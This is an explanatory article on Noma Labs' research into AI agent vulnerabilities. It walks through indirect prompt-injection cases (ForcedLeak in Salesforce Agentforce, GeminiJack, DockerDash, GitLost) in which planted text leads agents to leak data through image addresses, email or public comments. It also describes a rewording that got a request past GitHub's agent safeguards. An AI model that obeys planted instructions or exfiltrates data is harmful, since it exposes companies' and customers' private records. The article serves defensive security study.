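# Noma Security's blog and Noma Labs research on AI agent vulnerabilities

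## What is Noma Labs, and what does it publish?

Noma Security is an Israeli company that sells software for securing AI systems, and Noma Labs is its research group. The group looks for flaws in AI agents and in the tools developers use to build them. Agents are language models that can read data, call tools and act on behalf of a user or a company. Noma Labs names each flaw it finds, reports it to the vendor and publishes an account on the company's blog. The best known is ForcedLeak, which Noma published in September 2025. It affected Agentforce, the agent product that Salesforce sells alongside its customer database.

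Niv Braun, the chief executive, and Alon Tron, the chief technology officer, founded the company in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli AI security startup Noma launches with $32M* (2024) reported that it launched publicly on 31 October 2024 with $32 million in funding. Its backers included current and former security chiefs from McDonald's, Google DeepMind and Atlassian. Nine months later, Noma raised another $100 million in a round led by the investment firm Evolution Equity Partners. SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Noma Security closes $100M funding round* (2025) reported that several dozen organizations were customers. Scheer (2025) reported for Reuters that Noma had raised $132 million in total. Noma did not disclose its valuation, but Globes' *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m* cited unnamed sources who put it at $400 million. By September 2026, the company had about 150 employees.

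The larger funding round came six weeks after AgentSmith, a widely reported Noma Labs finding. Cox (2025) discussed the two events together in *60,000 Ways To Get AI Agents Wrong*, a security newsletter, and called the round the largest to date for any AI security company. The timing does not show that the research attracted the investment, though the research is unlikely to have hurt.

Noma sells four products. "AI security posture management" keeps an inventory of a company's models, data and agents and checks how staff have configured them. The red teaming product stages mock attacks on a customer's own systems. Detection and response monitors prompts and answers while a system is running and blocks those that look malicious, and access control limits what an agent may reach. In CTech's *Noma*, an interview feature from September 2026, the company bases all four on the claim that agents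 rely on a model's behavior to keep trusted and untrusted things apart, a job that code used to do. Noma argues that a vendor cannot patch this like a bug, so customers have to contain it. This is a serious technical position that also gives customers a reason to buy Noma's products.

### What appears on the blog

The Noma Labs disclosures are the part of Noma's output that outsiders read. The ForcedLeak post, which the forum user Nytro (2025) copied in *ForcedLeak*, follows the usual form. It opens with an executive summary with a severity score, a short account of the attack, and the vendor's response. Noma sometimes gives journalists the material early. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) drew on research that Noma had shared in advance, so the first news story and the blog post came out the same day.

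Whitepapers cover agents in general rather than a single flaw. Some of their ideas seem to have influenced a May 2026 Security Boulevard article by Jack Poller, whose tags include Noma's name and the phrases "Lethal by Design" and "No Excessive CAP Framework". Poller writes that connections between agents and outside tools leave structured logs, but the "skills" that steer an agent's reasoning leave investigators almost nothing to examine.

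The rest is explanatory and promotional writing. In August 2025 Noma announced a product for securing agents. The announcement, *Noma Security Launches Industry's First Comprehensive AI Agent Security Solution*, which Seals (2025) posted for the *Disaster Recovery Journal*, presents the company as the first able to secure agents at scale. Noma promises to cover agents including Salesforce Agentforce, GitHub Copilot and anything that engineers build with LangChain, a popular programming framework. Noma Labs has published flaws in products from all three vendors. A later release, Noma Security's *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026), describes the company as "market-leading".

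Agents were not the first subject. Noma's early writing was about the AI supply chain, meaning everything that goes into a model before anyone uses it. NHI Mgmt Group (2025), which covers the security of machine accounts, summarized a Noma post called *Data and AI Lifecycle 101*. The post argued that AI applications depend on a chain of datasets, notebooks, pipelines, model registries and running services that sits apart from ordinary software development, and that security teams have little sight of it. (A notebook here is an interactive document in which data scientists write and run code. A pipeline is the automated process that moves and prepares data.)

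Braun expanded on this reasoning in Help Net Security's *Securing AI’s new frontier* on 4 December 2024, saying that the people who build models work separately from software developers and use different tools. Standard code scanners do not support those tools, yet the company's application security team is still responsible for the result. In a podcast transcribed in Metacast's *Niv Braun on AI Security Measures and Emerging Threats*, Braun said that nobody scans the code in the notebooks or checks the pipelines for bad settings.

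The most concrete risk Braun described was malicious open-source models. Teams download models from sites such as Hugging Face to save time, and a malicious one can bring in a backdoor or let an attacker run commands. Braun also warned that an attacker may be able to extract confidential training data from a finished model. To reduce these risks, Braun recommended keeping an inventory of AI components, recording which data went into which model, and monitoring prompts and answers live. The platform Noma had launched five weeks earlier already offered all three.

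SecurityWeek quoted Braun at the launch as saying that misconfigured pipelines and malicious models had already compromised organizations, and that an AI equivalent of SolarWinds or Log4Shell was only a matter of time. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers reached thousands of organizations through one supplier's software update. Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging component used in much of the world's software. The comparison between models and software packages is sound, but the claim about existing victims is weaker evidence because Braun was launching a product meant to address the problem. The notes SC Media published for a Noma-sponsored podcast episode with Braun are less dramatic. They describe much of AI security as the dull software security work that teams have done for decades.

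Noma Labs kept studying supply-chain risks when it moved to agents, but the borrowed component was now an agent instead of a model. AgentSmith, the first disclosure to draw wide coverage, concerned LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. According to The Hacker News (2025), the danger came from adopting an agent from a public collection after its author had set it up to send traffic through a hostile server.

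### How an attack on an agent works

Most of the later disclosures share a basic pattern. In an invented example, an office has an AI agent that reads incoming email and can open the firm's files and send replies. A stranger sends the office an email that includes instructions for the agent to find the payroll file and forward it to an outside address. Later, an employee asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail.

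The agent now reads the stranger's message along with the other emails. A language model receives the employee's request and the emails as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell which instructions have authority, so it may treat the stranger's instructions as part of its task. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* explains the term in much the same way. Sending the payroll file to the stranger's address is exfiltration, the movement of data to someone who is not entitled to it.

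Nobody in this example broke in. Anyone may email the office, the employee made an ordinary request, and the agent had permission to open the file and send mail. The attack worked because the agent treated the email's text as trustworthy, and the office then assumed that an employee wanted whatever the agent sent. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told CTech that "the attacker does not necessarily need your credentials"; influence over something the agent will read can be enough. Researchers often call such attacks zero-click, meaning that the victim makes no mistake and does nothing unusual, though whether asking for a summary counts as a click is disputed.

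The theft depends on a combination that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". His *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists its parts as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them would have protected the payroll file, because the attack needs all three. Unfortunately, an office buys such an agent to open private files, read mail from strangers and send information out. When Noma published ForcedLeak, Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025) called it a classic case of the trifecta.

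The agent also needs a way to reach the mailbox and the files. Often this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. A program that offers a tool through MCP is called an MCP server. The text it returns goes directly into what the agent reads, so choosing a server is a security decision. According to MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, developers rarely treat it as one and instead look at a server's popularity, skim its documentation and connect it.

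In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes only after the vendor has had time to fix it. For instance, Salesforce had patched Agentforce by the time Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* appeared. Public databases then often list the flaw under a CVE number, and many entries include a CVSS score.

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. An assessor calculates one from a flaw's technical properties, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage could follow. The score doesn't measure whether anyone was harmed, and assessors can score the same flaw differently. For example, Noma disclosed ContextCrush, a flaw in Context7, which is an MCP server that supplies coding assistants with up-to-date documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*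 reported it as critical, a label that CVSS reserves for 9.0 and above. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* scored it 6.4, which is medium. According to VulnCheck's entry, an attacker needs a basic account and a user has to be involved. The entry rates the potential damage as high, but all of it is to systems connected to Context7 rather than to Context7 itself, which is common with flaws in AI agents.

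### How the team looks for flaws

Levi calls Noma Labs a small and very senior team. Levi was a software developer before moving into security, and reached the global top ten in PayPal's and Google's bug bounty programs.

A project usually begins with a new AI product, agent framework or developer platform. The researchers first work out its architecture, including where untrusted input enters, what the agent trusts, what permissions and tools it has, and where information can leave. The office agent takes input from the mailbox, trusts what it finds there, is allowed to open payroll, and can send data out by email, so researchers could see the attack before writing it. The team then starts what Levi calls "breaking assumptions". Once an attack works, the researchers reproduce it, assess its practical impact and report it to the vendor. Noma's engineers turn the findings into protections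 in the company's own platform.

Levi would rather show that ten products share a faulty design assumption than find one more product that has it. Levi said the strongest research teams will be the ones "naming the security problems" that occupy the industry for years. Asked for the group's most significant finding, Levi chose GitLost, a flaw in GitHub's agent workflows. Levi conceded that models were already known to obey planted text, but thought GitLost was new in showing what happens when such a model runs inside an automated process with permissions the attacker lacks.

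This helps to explain the catchy names and why some disclosures describe a whole class of systems. *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking* (Ahmed, 2026) covered one such disclosure in September 2026, about a flaw Noma calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. The attack involves no prompt injection. The advice relayed in Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection* (2026) makes it fairly clear that the fault lies in an automated workflow that holds a powerful, permanent key and does not track who is asking, so an outsider's request runs with the workflow's own rights. Noma recommends passing the requester's identity along with each request and checking it before every access to data.

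### The main disclosures

The table lists the main named findings from June 2025 to September 2026. The dates in the last two rows are those of the public vulnerability record or the press report. The GitLost entry relies on SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The RufRoot entry relies on NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), from its Spanish counterpart.

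| Name | Date | Product | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSmith | 17 June 2025 | LangSmith | A shared agent could capture its users' prompts and access keys | The Hacker News |
| ForcedLeak | 25 September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | An outsider could extract customer records | Nytro |
| GeminiJack | 9 December 2025 | Google Gemini Enterprise | Text planted in shared files could make the assistant leak company data | Security Boulevard, CTech |
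| DockerDash | February 2026 | Docker | A demonstrated attack by way of MCP | MCPProxy |
| ContextCrush | By mid-March 2026 | Context7 | Poisoned instructions could make coding assistants leak credentials and delete files | VulnCheck |
| GitLost | 7 July 2026 | GitHub Agentic Workflows | One public post could draw out data from private code repositories | SiliconANGLE |
| RufRoot | 9 July 2026 | Ruflo | Anyone who could reach the server could run commands and read access keys | NVD, INCIBE |
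| Workflow Identity Hijacking | 9 September 2026 | AI workflows that accept outside requests | An outsider could obtain internal data by asking for it | Ahmed |

Noma Labs has also published a finding called GrafanaGhost, about the monitoring software Grafana.

RufRoot differs from the others because it has a conventional cause. It is a flaw in Ruflo, an open-source program for running groups of AI agents, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* credits Noma Labs with the warning about it. INCIBE lists the flaw at 10.0, the highest possible score. In the default setup, the MCP component accepted commands from the network without requiring a login, so an attack did not depend on a model misreading anything. The developers fixed the flaw with an ordinary update, version 3.16.3. Noma's claim that vendors cannot patch the weakness of agents like a bug therefore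 does not apply here. The notes to Braun's podcast episode, which describe dull and familiar software security, fit the case better.

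## How did the ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce work, and did the fix hold?

ForcedLeak is a better test than RufRoot of Noma's claim that vendors cannot patch agents like ordinary software. Salesforce stopped the attack that Noma demonstrated, but two other security firms have since extracted data from the same product, and one of them bypassed the main fix within about nine months.

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to record who their customers are and what they might buy. Agentforce is its platform for building AI agents that work with those records. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, businesses use these agents for multi-step tasks in sales, marketing and commerce, without constant human supervision. An employee types a request, and the agent looks up the records and writes a reply.

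Web-to-Lead, a much simpler feature, gives a company a public form for collecting leads, or possible customers. Anyone can enter a name, an employer and a description of what they want, and Salesforce stores each entry as a record in the company's CRM database. According to Noma's post, companies often use the form at conferences and trade shows. The feature is designed to let strangers write to the database, and the attack needed no other access.

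### From the form to the agent

Noma's researchers enabled Web-to-Lead and looked for a field long enough to hold instructions. The description field holds 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields hold 40 or 80 each. The researchers also asked the agent a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce, and it answered. Noma took this as a sign that Salesforce had not confined the agent to its job. This is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that answers trivia might still refuse to hand over customer records.

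The researchers then submitted a lead whose description looked like a list of questions. It included a request for the email addresses of the company's leads and an instruction for the agent to end its reply with an image. The first failure of trust came when Salesforce saved the entry like any other inquiry, which placed a stranger's text among the company's own records.

The planted text had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead. Noma also wrote the employee's request, which told the agent to look up the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. Noma fairly presents this as a standard business request, but it gave the planted text more authority than a request for a summary would have, because it told the agent to answer whatever the lead asked. The demonstration therefore shows that one sensible request could set off the attack, but not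 how many others would.

The agent followed both the employee's instructions and the stranger's, which is indirect prompt injection. A human assistant would probably have noticed that a prospective customer should not be asking for everyone else's email address, but the agent had no such check. Noma lists weak limits on what the agent could query among the causes. This seems to me the most important cause after the injection itself, because an agent that could open only the lead under discussion would have had very little to leak.

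At this stage, the addresses were in a reply shown to an employee who was entitled to see them, so the attacker still needed a way to get them out.

### Why an image can leak data

A web page usually contains the addresses of its pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and the browser requests each file from the server at its address. An address can include extra text after the file's name, which websites use for harmless things such as requesting a particular size. The server receives the whole address and can log it.

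Whoever runs the server can therefore read anything in the address. If an agent writes an image address that ends in a list of customers' emails, the browser sends that list to the server as soon as it tries to display the picture. This happens even if the employee clicks on nothing and the picture does not exist. In Noma's attack, the data was in the request for the picture, not in an image file as The Hacker News (2025) described. Noma ran a server on Amazon's cloud that logged these requests and picked out the data.

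Salesforce defended against this with a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a browser may load images and other content. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for about $5, and browsers continued to accept content from it.

Nobody had checked that Salesforce still owned a domain its policy approved. This was the easiest of the failures to avoid, and it has little to do with AI, because an expired domain on an approved list is dangerous on any website. Noma wrote that exfiltration would have been impossible without the expired domain. That is true of the image route Noma used, but a later attack on Agentforce sent data out by email.

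### What Noma showed

In a proof of concept, the researchers got leads' email addresses into their own server's logs. There is no known case of anyone using ForcedLeak to steal data. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the flaw, according to the outlet's report, which updategamers (2025) reposted.

Noma also warns of the loss of sales plans and internal communications, tampering with customer records and movement into other systems connected to Salesforce. Some of this is plausible for an agent with broad access, but Noma did not demonstrate it. The flaw's CVSS score of 9.4 (initially 9.1, according to Hackread) is not proof of these effects either, because it rates what an attack could do.

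An instruction planted in a lead can sit in the database for months before an employee asks about that lead, and no change to Agentforce would remove text planted before the fix. Noma therefore told customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries.

### What Salesforce repaired

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates the main fix to 8 September, 42 days after the report. Noma published its findings on 25 September, 59 days after reporting the flaw. Salesforce does not tell researchers when to expect a fix.

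Salesforce made two repairs. It took back control of the expired domain, so nobody else could buy it as Noma had. Willison describes this repair slightly differently, as an audit and correction of the content security policy. Either change would have stopped the attack as Noma built it, but neither would have protected against another weak entry on the policy's allowlist.

Salesforce's broader fix was to extend Trusted URLs, an existing feature that lets customers' administrators list the outside web addresses their organization's Salesforce pages may use. Salesforce's developer documentation describes the underlying policy as a guard against code injection, a much older problem than AI agents. From 8 September, Salesforce applied the list to the output of Agentforce and of Einstein, its other line of AI features. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce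 and Einstein AI*, an agent could no longer produce or call an outside address unless an administrator had approved it.

This moved some of the work to customers. Any agent that linked to an outside feedback form or help page would lose the link until an administrator added the domain. Each addition applies across the customer's whole Salesforce organization, even if only one agent needs it.

An address list can also go wrong in other ways. The security vendor PromptArmor advises administrators not to approve patterns that cover sites where anyone can publish, and to forbid images from a domain unless the images are needed. A customer who lets a listed domain lapse recreates the mistake Noma found.

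Both repairs make it harder for data to leave, but an agent that reads a stranger's instructions may still follow them and collect the records. Salesforce acknowledged this in a notice quoted by The Hacker News, where it called the list a "defense-in-depth control" against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Defense in depth means adding layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails, and Salesforce meant the list to hold when the model failed to resist planted text.

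Salesforce concedes in a white paper on the risks of language models that, because models do not clearly separate instructions from data, there is "no certain method to prevent such attacks". It does offer protections, including a setting, described by PromptArmor, that replaces sensitive data with placeholders before a prompt reaches the model, so a manipulated agent has less to leak.

Restricting where the agent could send data was a reasonable choice, because it was the part of the lethal trifecta that Salesforce could limit with the least damage to the product. A sales agent isn't much use if it can't read new leads or look up customers, but it works almost as well without loading pictures from unknown websites. The difficulty is that an agent usually has more than one way to send data out.

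### The same form, two more exits

In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, which again began with instructions entered in a public lead form. According to longform.social, when an employee asked the agent to review the lead, the agent collected CRM data and emailed it to an outsider. One submission could extract many lead records, and Claw Times adds that Capsule found no cap on the volume.

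PipeLeak bypassed the Trusted URLs control without breaking it, because a list of approved web addresses does not restrict what an agent may put in an email. In Noma's own test, the employee had asked the agent to draft an email to the lead, so email was visible from the start as a second way to leak data.

According to Claw Times, Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for a person's confirmation by default before they take actions by email. This is a stronger repair in one respect, because a person can notice that a message to a stranger contains the customer list. But it also reduces the independence that Salesforce sells Agentforce for, and it depends on the employee reading the message.

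SalesBleed is the more direct test of whether the fix held. It came from Zenity, which competes with Noma in selling security for AI agents. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity told Salesforce about it in June 2026. Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September, a day short of a year after ForcedLeak.

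The attack entered through Web-to-Lead, as before. The agent read the planted text while handling the record and looked up account data, including company names and deal sizes. Trusted URLs should have kept this data from leaving by removing unapproved addresses from the agent's output, but Zenity found a network route that the filter did not block, and the data left that way. Zenity noted that an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical setup includes accounts and contacts.

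The fix stopped the original attack but not a variation of it. Salesforce responded to SalesBleed by again blocking the way data got out, this time by closing the gap in the address filtering. Nothing in Poireault's account suggests that the agent got better at recognizing a stranger's instructions, and Zenity warned that any agent with the same mix of outside text, rich output and access to private data has the same weakness.

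Poireault's article calls SalesBleed zero-click, which is accurate only if an employee's ordinary request to the agent does not count as a click. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM"), reports that the planted instruction stayed inactive in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record. ForcedLeak was zero-click by the same standard, since Noma's post also lists an employee's request as a step in that attack.

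### Was ForcedLeak new?

Noma called ForcedLeak "an entirely new attack surface", but Itay Ravia, the head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was "a subset of these same EchoLeak primitives". He meant that it used building blocks Aim Labs had already published.

In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot read it along with the user's own material. Copilot then wrote private data into an image address, as Agentforce later did. Microsoft also had a content security policy, but EchoLeak bypassed it through a Microsoft domain that the policy trusted. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations among the data at risk, a wider range than Noma demonstrated in Salesforce.

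The two attacks differ mainly in how the text gets in and how the data gets past the policy. EchoLeak used an email and relied on a domain that Microsoft still ran. ForcedLeak used a web form and relied on a domain that Salesforce had abandoned and Noma bought. These differences matter to anyone fixing the products, but they do not amount to a new kind of attack.

The technique is also older than EchoLeak. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to make Microsoft's Bing agent leak data through an image. Zenity also points to its own work on Salesforce, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, which showed that outsiders could plant instructions in CRM records through public customer-service forms. The instructions stayed dormant until an employee's question brought them up. That attack could corrupt or manipulate records,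 according to Zenity, while Noma's leaked them.

Aim Labs and Zenity benefit from claiming to have been first, but their dates are accurate, and Willison, who had no competing disclosure, also called ForcedLeak a "classic" example of leakage through images. This doesn't mean Noma copied anyone, since it reported the flaw to Salesforce in July, before Zenity's talk. Noma's own contribution was finding the expired domain and showing the whole chain working in a widely used product, which gave Salesforce something specific to fix.

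Zenity argued in its article on ForcedLeak that vendors could not fully patch these risks and that customers needed a separate layer of security, which Zenity sells. It expected leaks through images and trusted sites to recur. A year later, Zenity's own researchers supported the broader argument with SalesBleed, and Microsoft's experience has been similar. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) described in *ReLeak* three new ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, again starting from an email.

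## What have its other disclosures found?

In ForcedLeak, an agent followed instructions in a stranger's text while using an employee's access. Noma Labs found the same weakness in products from Docker, Google and GitHub, where the text arrived in a software label, a shared document or a public post. Three other findings, including an early one called AgentSmith, have different causes.

### AgentSmith and the borrowed agent

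LangSmith includes the Prompt Hub, a public library where developers share prompts and ready-made agents. An agent's author can choose which server runs its model. This setting lets developers test a prompt on any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but an attacker could enter their own server and publish the agent. According to The Hacker News, anyone who then tried the agent sent their prompts through that server, along with any files they uploaded and the key to their OpenAI account.

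A thief with that key could run up the victim's bill or access data the victim kept with OpenAI. The victim would see nothing wrong, because the server could pass each request to a real model and return its answer. Copying the agent into a company's workspace also copied the server setting, so the leak would continue as long as the company used the agent.

Users trusted the agent because it was in LangChain's library, and LangSmith let the agent's author decide where a user's key was sent. The attack used an ordinary setting that the user had no reason to inspect, and did not involve a model misreading anything.

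Noma reported the flaw, which has a CVSS score of 8.8, on 29 October 2024, two days before its own public launch. LangChain fixed it on 6 November and added a warning for anyone copying an agent that uses a custom server. Noma published its account more than seven months later. According to BeyondMachines, LangSmith's customers include Microsoft and DHL, and LangChain said that the problem was limited to public sharing in the Prompt Hub. A customer that ran only its own agents would therefore have been safe.

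Even with a warning, users must judge for themselves whether a stranger's agent is safe. Thomas Richards of the security firm Black Duck told Security Magazine that such libraries would remain targets until their operators vetted what people upload. A similar problem has since appeared in the LangSmith code that developers build into their own applications. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582*, a public advisory, warns that an application that loads a malicious prompt from the library could send its model traffic to an attacker's server.

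### DockerDash and the label that became a command

Docker packages a program and everything it needs to run into a file called an image, which developers often share publicly. Each image can carry labels, which are short notes such as a version number or the maintainer's name. Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, reads these labels when a developer asks about an image.

Noma put instructions in a label. Gordon treated them as part of its task and passed them to the MCP Gateway, the component that relays an agent's requests to its tools. The gateway treated a request from Gordon as one the developer wanted, and a tool carried it out with the developer's Docker privileges. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Levi as saying "every stage happens with zero validation". The attack is indirect prompt injection through an unusual text field, though Noma calls it "Meta-Context Injection".

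The damage depended on where Gordon ran. In the cloud and command-line versions, an attacker could run commands on the victim's system. In Docker Desktop, Gordon could only read data, so the attack collected information such as the installed tools, the folders that containers could open and the network layout. That information would help someone plan a further attack, but collecting it is much less serious than running commands.

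Docker fixed the flaw in version 4.50.0 in November 2025, and Noma published its findings in February 2026. Blueinfy's *DockerDash* (2026) reports that Gordon now asks for confirmation before running any MCP tool. It also blocks user-supplied image URLs, which closes the kind of route ForcedLeak used to send data out.

The confirmation step matters more, because it corrects a mistaken assumption in the gateway's design. A developer who asked what an image contains can see that something is wrong when the assistant proposes to stop a container. Version 4.50.0 also fixed a flaw found by another firm, Pillar Security, in which the planted text was in the description of a Docker Hub repository. Asking before any tool runs protects against both flaws, while cleaning up labels alone would have left the second one open.

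### GeminiJack and the poisoned search

Google's Gemini Enterprise lets employees ask questions across their company's email, calendars and documents. The system retrieves items that look relevant and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use company records that weren't in its training data, but some of those records may come from outsiders.

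In GeminiJack, an attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. According to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025), the attack began when any employee later ran a standard search. The system retrieved the planted item along with genuine ones, and the model followed the hidden instructions. The model could search the mail, calendars and documents the company had connected, and the data it found left the company in an image request, as in ForcedLeak.

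The failure occurred during retrieval, when the system selected text because it matched the question, then gave a stranger's document the same level of trust as a colleague's.

Noma called GeminiJack zero-click, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* said that it required no user interaction. TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* said more precisely that it required none "beyond a normal search". The label still fits GeminiJack better than ForcedLeak. ForcedLeak required an Agentforce user to ask about the planted lead, but a Gemini user could trigger GeminiJack while searching for something else and never learn that the planted document existed.

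Noma reported the flaw to Google the day it found it in June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. By the time of publication that December, Google had updated Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building AI search tools.

### GitLost and the public issue

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. Almost anyone can open an issue (a post that reports a bug or makes a request) in a public repository. GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, let a team describe a task in plain language and have an AI agent carry it out whenever a chosen event occurs.

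In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that ran whenever somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and posted a public comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting and slipped in a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

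The leaked file was a short placeholder in a repository that Noma owned. According to Expert Insights, the agent's safeguards blocked the request when it was made on its own, but allowed it after the researchers reworded it to look like part of a task already under way.

Noma wrote that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait. That is true of the workflow it tested, which was unusually exposed because Noma had supplied an extra credential that covered private repositories. GitHub's documentation states that an agent can read its own repository and public ones by default. An agent with an extra credential can also read everything that credential covers, unless the team sets a narrower limit.

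The documentation also describes a filter that applies automatically in public repositories and hides content from the agent unless the author has a role in the project or a maintainer has endorsed the content. MCP Directory's *GitLost* lists this filter among the defenses already running when the attack succeeded. The attack's success does not prove that a stranger's issue would have passed the filter, because Noma ran the attack in its own repository, where the filter would have allowed an issue from one of Noma's accounts. The researchers also assigned the issue themselves to start the workflow, although Levi found that other triggers worked too.

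Several developers objected on Noma's demonstration page that the researchers had granted the broad access themselves and then reported the result as GitHub's flaw. The researchers did grant that access. MCP Directory replied that a demonstration has to set up the condition it is testing, and that one credential for a whole organization is more convenient than one for each repository. This is a good reason to take GitLost seriously, but no one knows how many teams have combined such a credential with a workflow that answers the public.

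GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, warned developers that a manipulated agent might leak secrets through public comments. GitHub therefore doesn't let the agent post directly. A separate stage checks the type and number of posts the agent has requested, and removes passwords and keys. Noma's comment passed because the workflow allowed one comment and the private file contained no key. GitHub didn't check whether the text had come from a private repository.

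GitHub also knew about that gap. Its research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The system tracks where private data goes but does not yet block it from reaching the wrong place. GitHub plans to add that control.

Noma reported the flaw to GitHub before publishing and proposed a documentation note about sharing credentials between repositories. GitHub had not added one when The Next Web's *'GitLost'* covered the flaw, and it did not answer questions from The Register. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the risky setup, without issuing a CVE, an advisory or a public statement. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, also mentions the update and relays Noma's view that the underlying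 flaw remains. This was a weaker response than Docker's, because a warning does not help a team that set up its workflow earlier and never rereads the page.

The basic attack was already known. In May 2025, Willison described an exploit by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner that also used a malicious public issue to extract private information from an AI agent. That agent worked for an individual user through GitHub's MCP server. Noma applied the attack to an automated workflow, where nobody has to ask the agent to look at the issue.

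### When a workflow simply answers

Workflow Identity Hijacking needs no hidden instructions. Suppose a company connects its support inbox to an AI workflow that can search every customer's account. A stranger writes in and politely asks for another customer's recent invoices, and the workflow finds them and replies with them. The company built the workflow to do this kind of work, but the stranger had no right to ask for those invoices.

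Rankiteo lists web forms, GitHub issues and shared documents as other routes of attack. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells controls for powerful accounts, told Security Magazine that many organizations had already experienced the problem. Programmers have called the general problem the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. It occurs when a user gets a program with more authority than they have to act on their behalf.

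No single vendor can patch it, because the fault lies in how each company has connected its own systems. Noma recommends passing along the requester's identity, which would fix the invented support inbox. It would also have stopped GitLost, because an agent limited to what the issue's author could see would have had no access to the private file.

The same remedy would have done little against ForcedLeak, DockerDash or GeminiJack. In those attacks, a legitimate user who was often entitled to the data made the request, but an attacker had planted text in the material the agent read. A company therefore needs to know both who made a request and who wrote the text that shaped the answer.

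### RufRoot and the missing login

The NVD record supports Noma's account of RufRoot, a flaw that let intruders run commands and read access keys on a Ruflo server. SecurityWeek adds that Ruflo listened on all of the machine's network connections by default, and that intruders could start groups of agents at the owner's expense.

Attackers could also plant false patterns in the store that Ruflo's agents learn from, which would distort later answers for every user. Installing the update stops new intruders, but owners whose servers were open to the internet would still need to replace the keys and check the store.

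### What "Lethal by Design" counted

The statistics in *Lethal by Design*, Noma's whitepaper from spring 2026, mostly count capabilities rather than flaws. RufRoot shows the difference. Running commands is a capability that Ruflo's users want, and it became a flaw because Ruflo required no login.

Its best-known figure is that one in four MCP servers exposes an agent to the risk of code execution, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). Two summaries of Jack Poller's article on the whitepaper, daily.dev's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* and TheNote's of the same title, describe the sample as enterprise deployments. This suggests that Noma surveyed what companies had installed rather than trying to break into each server. daily.dev reports that 76% of the MCP servers had high-risk capabilities, and that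 60% of both servers and skills could make irreversible changes. TheNote instead gives the 60% figure as a share of deployments.

The figures show how much damage a misled agent could do, but they show little about how easily someone could mislead it. They don't mean that an attacker can take over a quarter of all MCP servers. A tool that runs a programmer's tests, for example, has to execute code, and it may be safe behind a login and a confirmation step. How far the figures apply beyond the companies surveyed depends on how many there were and how Noma chose them.

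The whitepaper also distinguishes MCP servers, whose activity a security team can log, from skills, which are written instructions that developers load into an agent. A skill's effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list in advance everything it might cause. Noma argues that most companies supervise only the servers.

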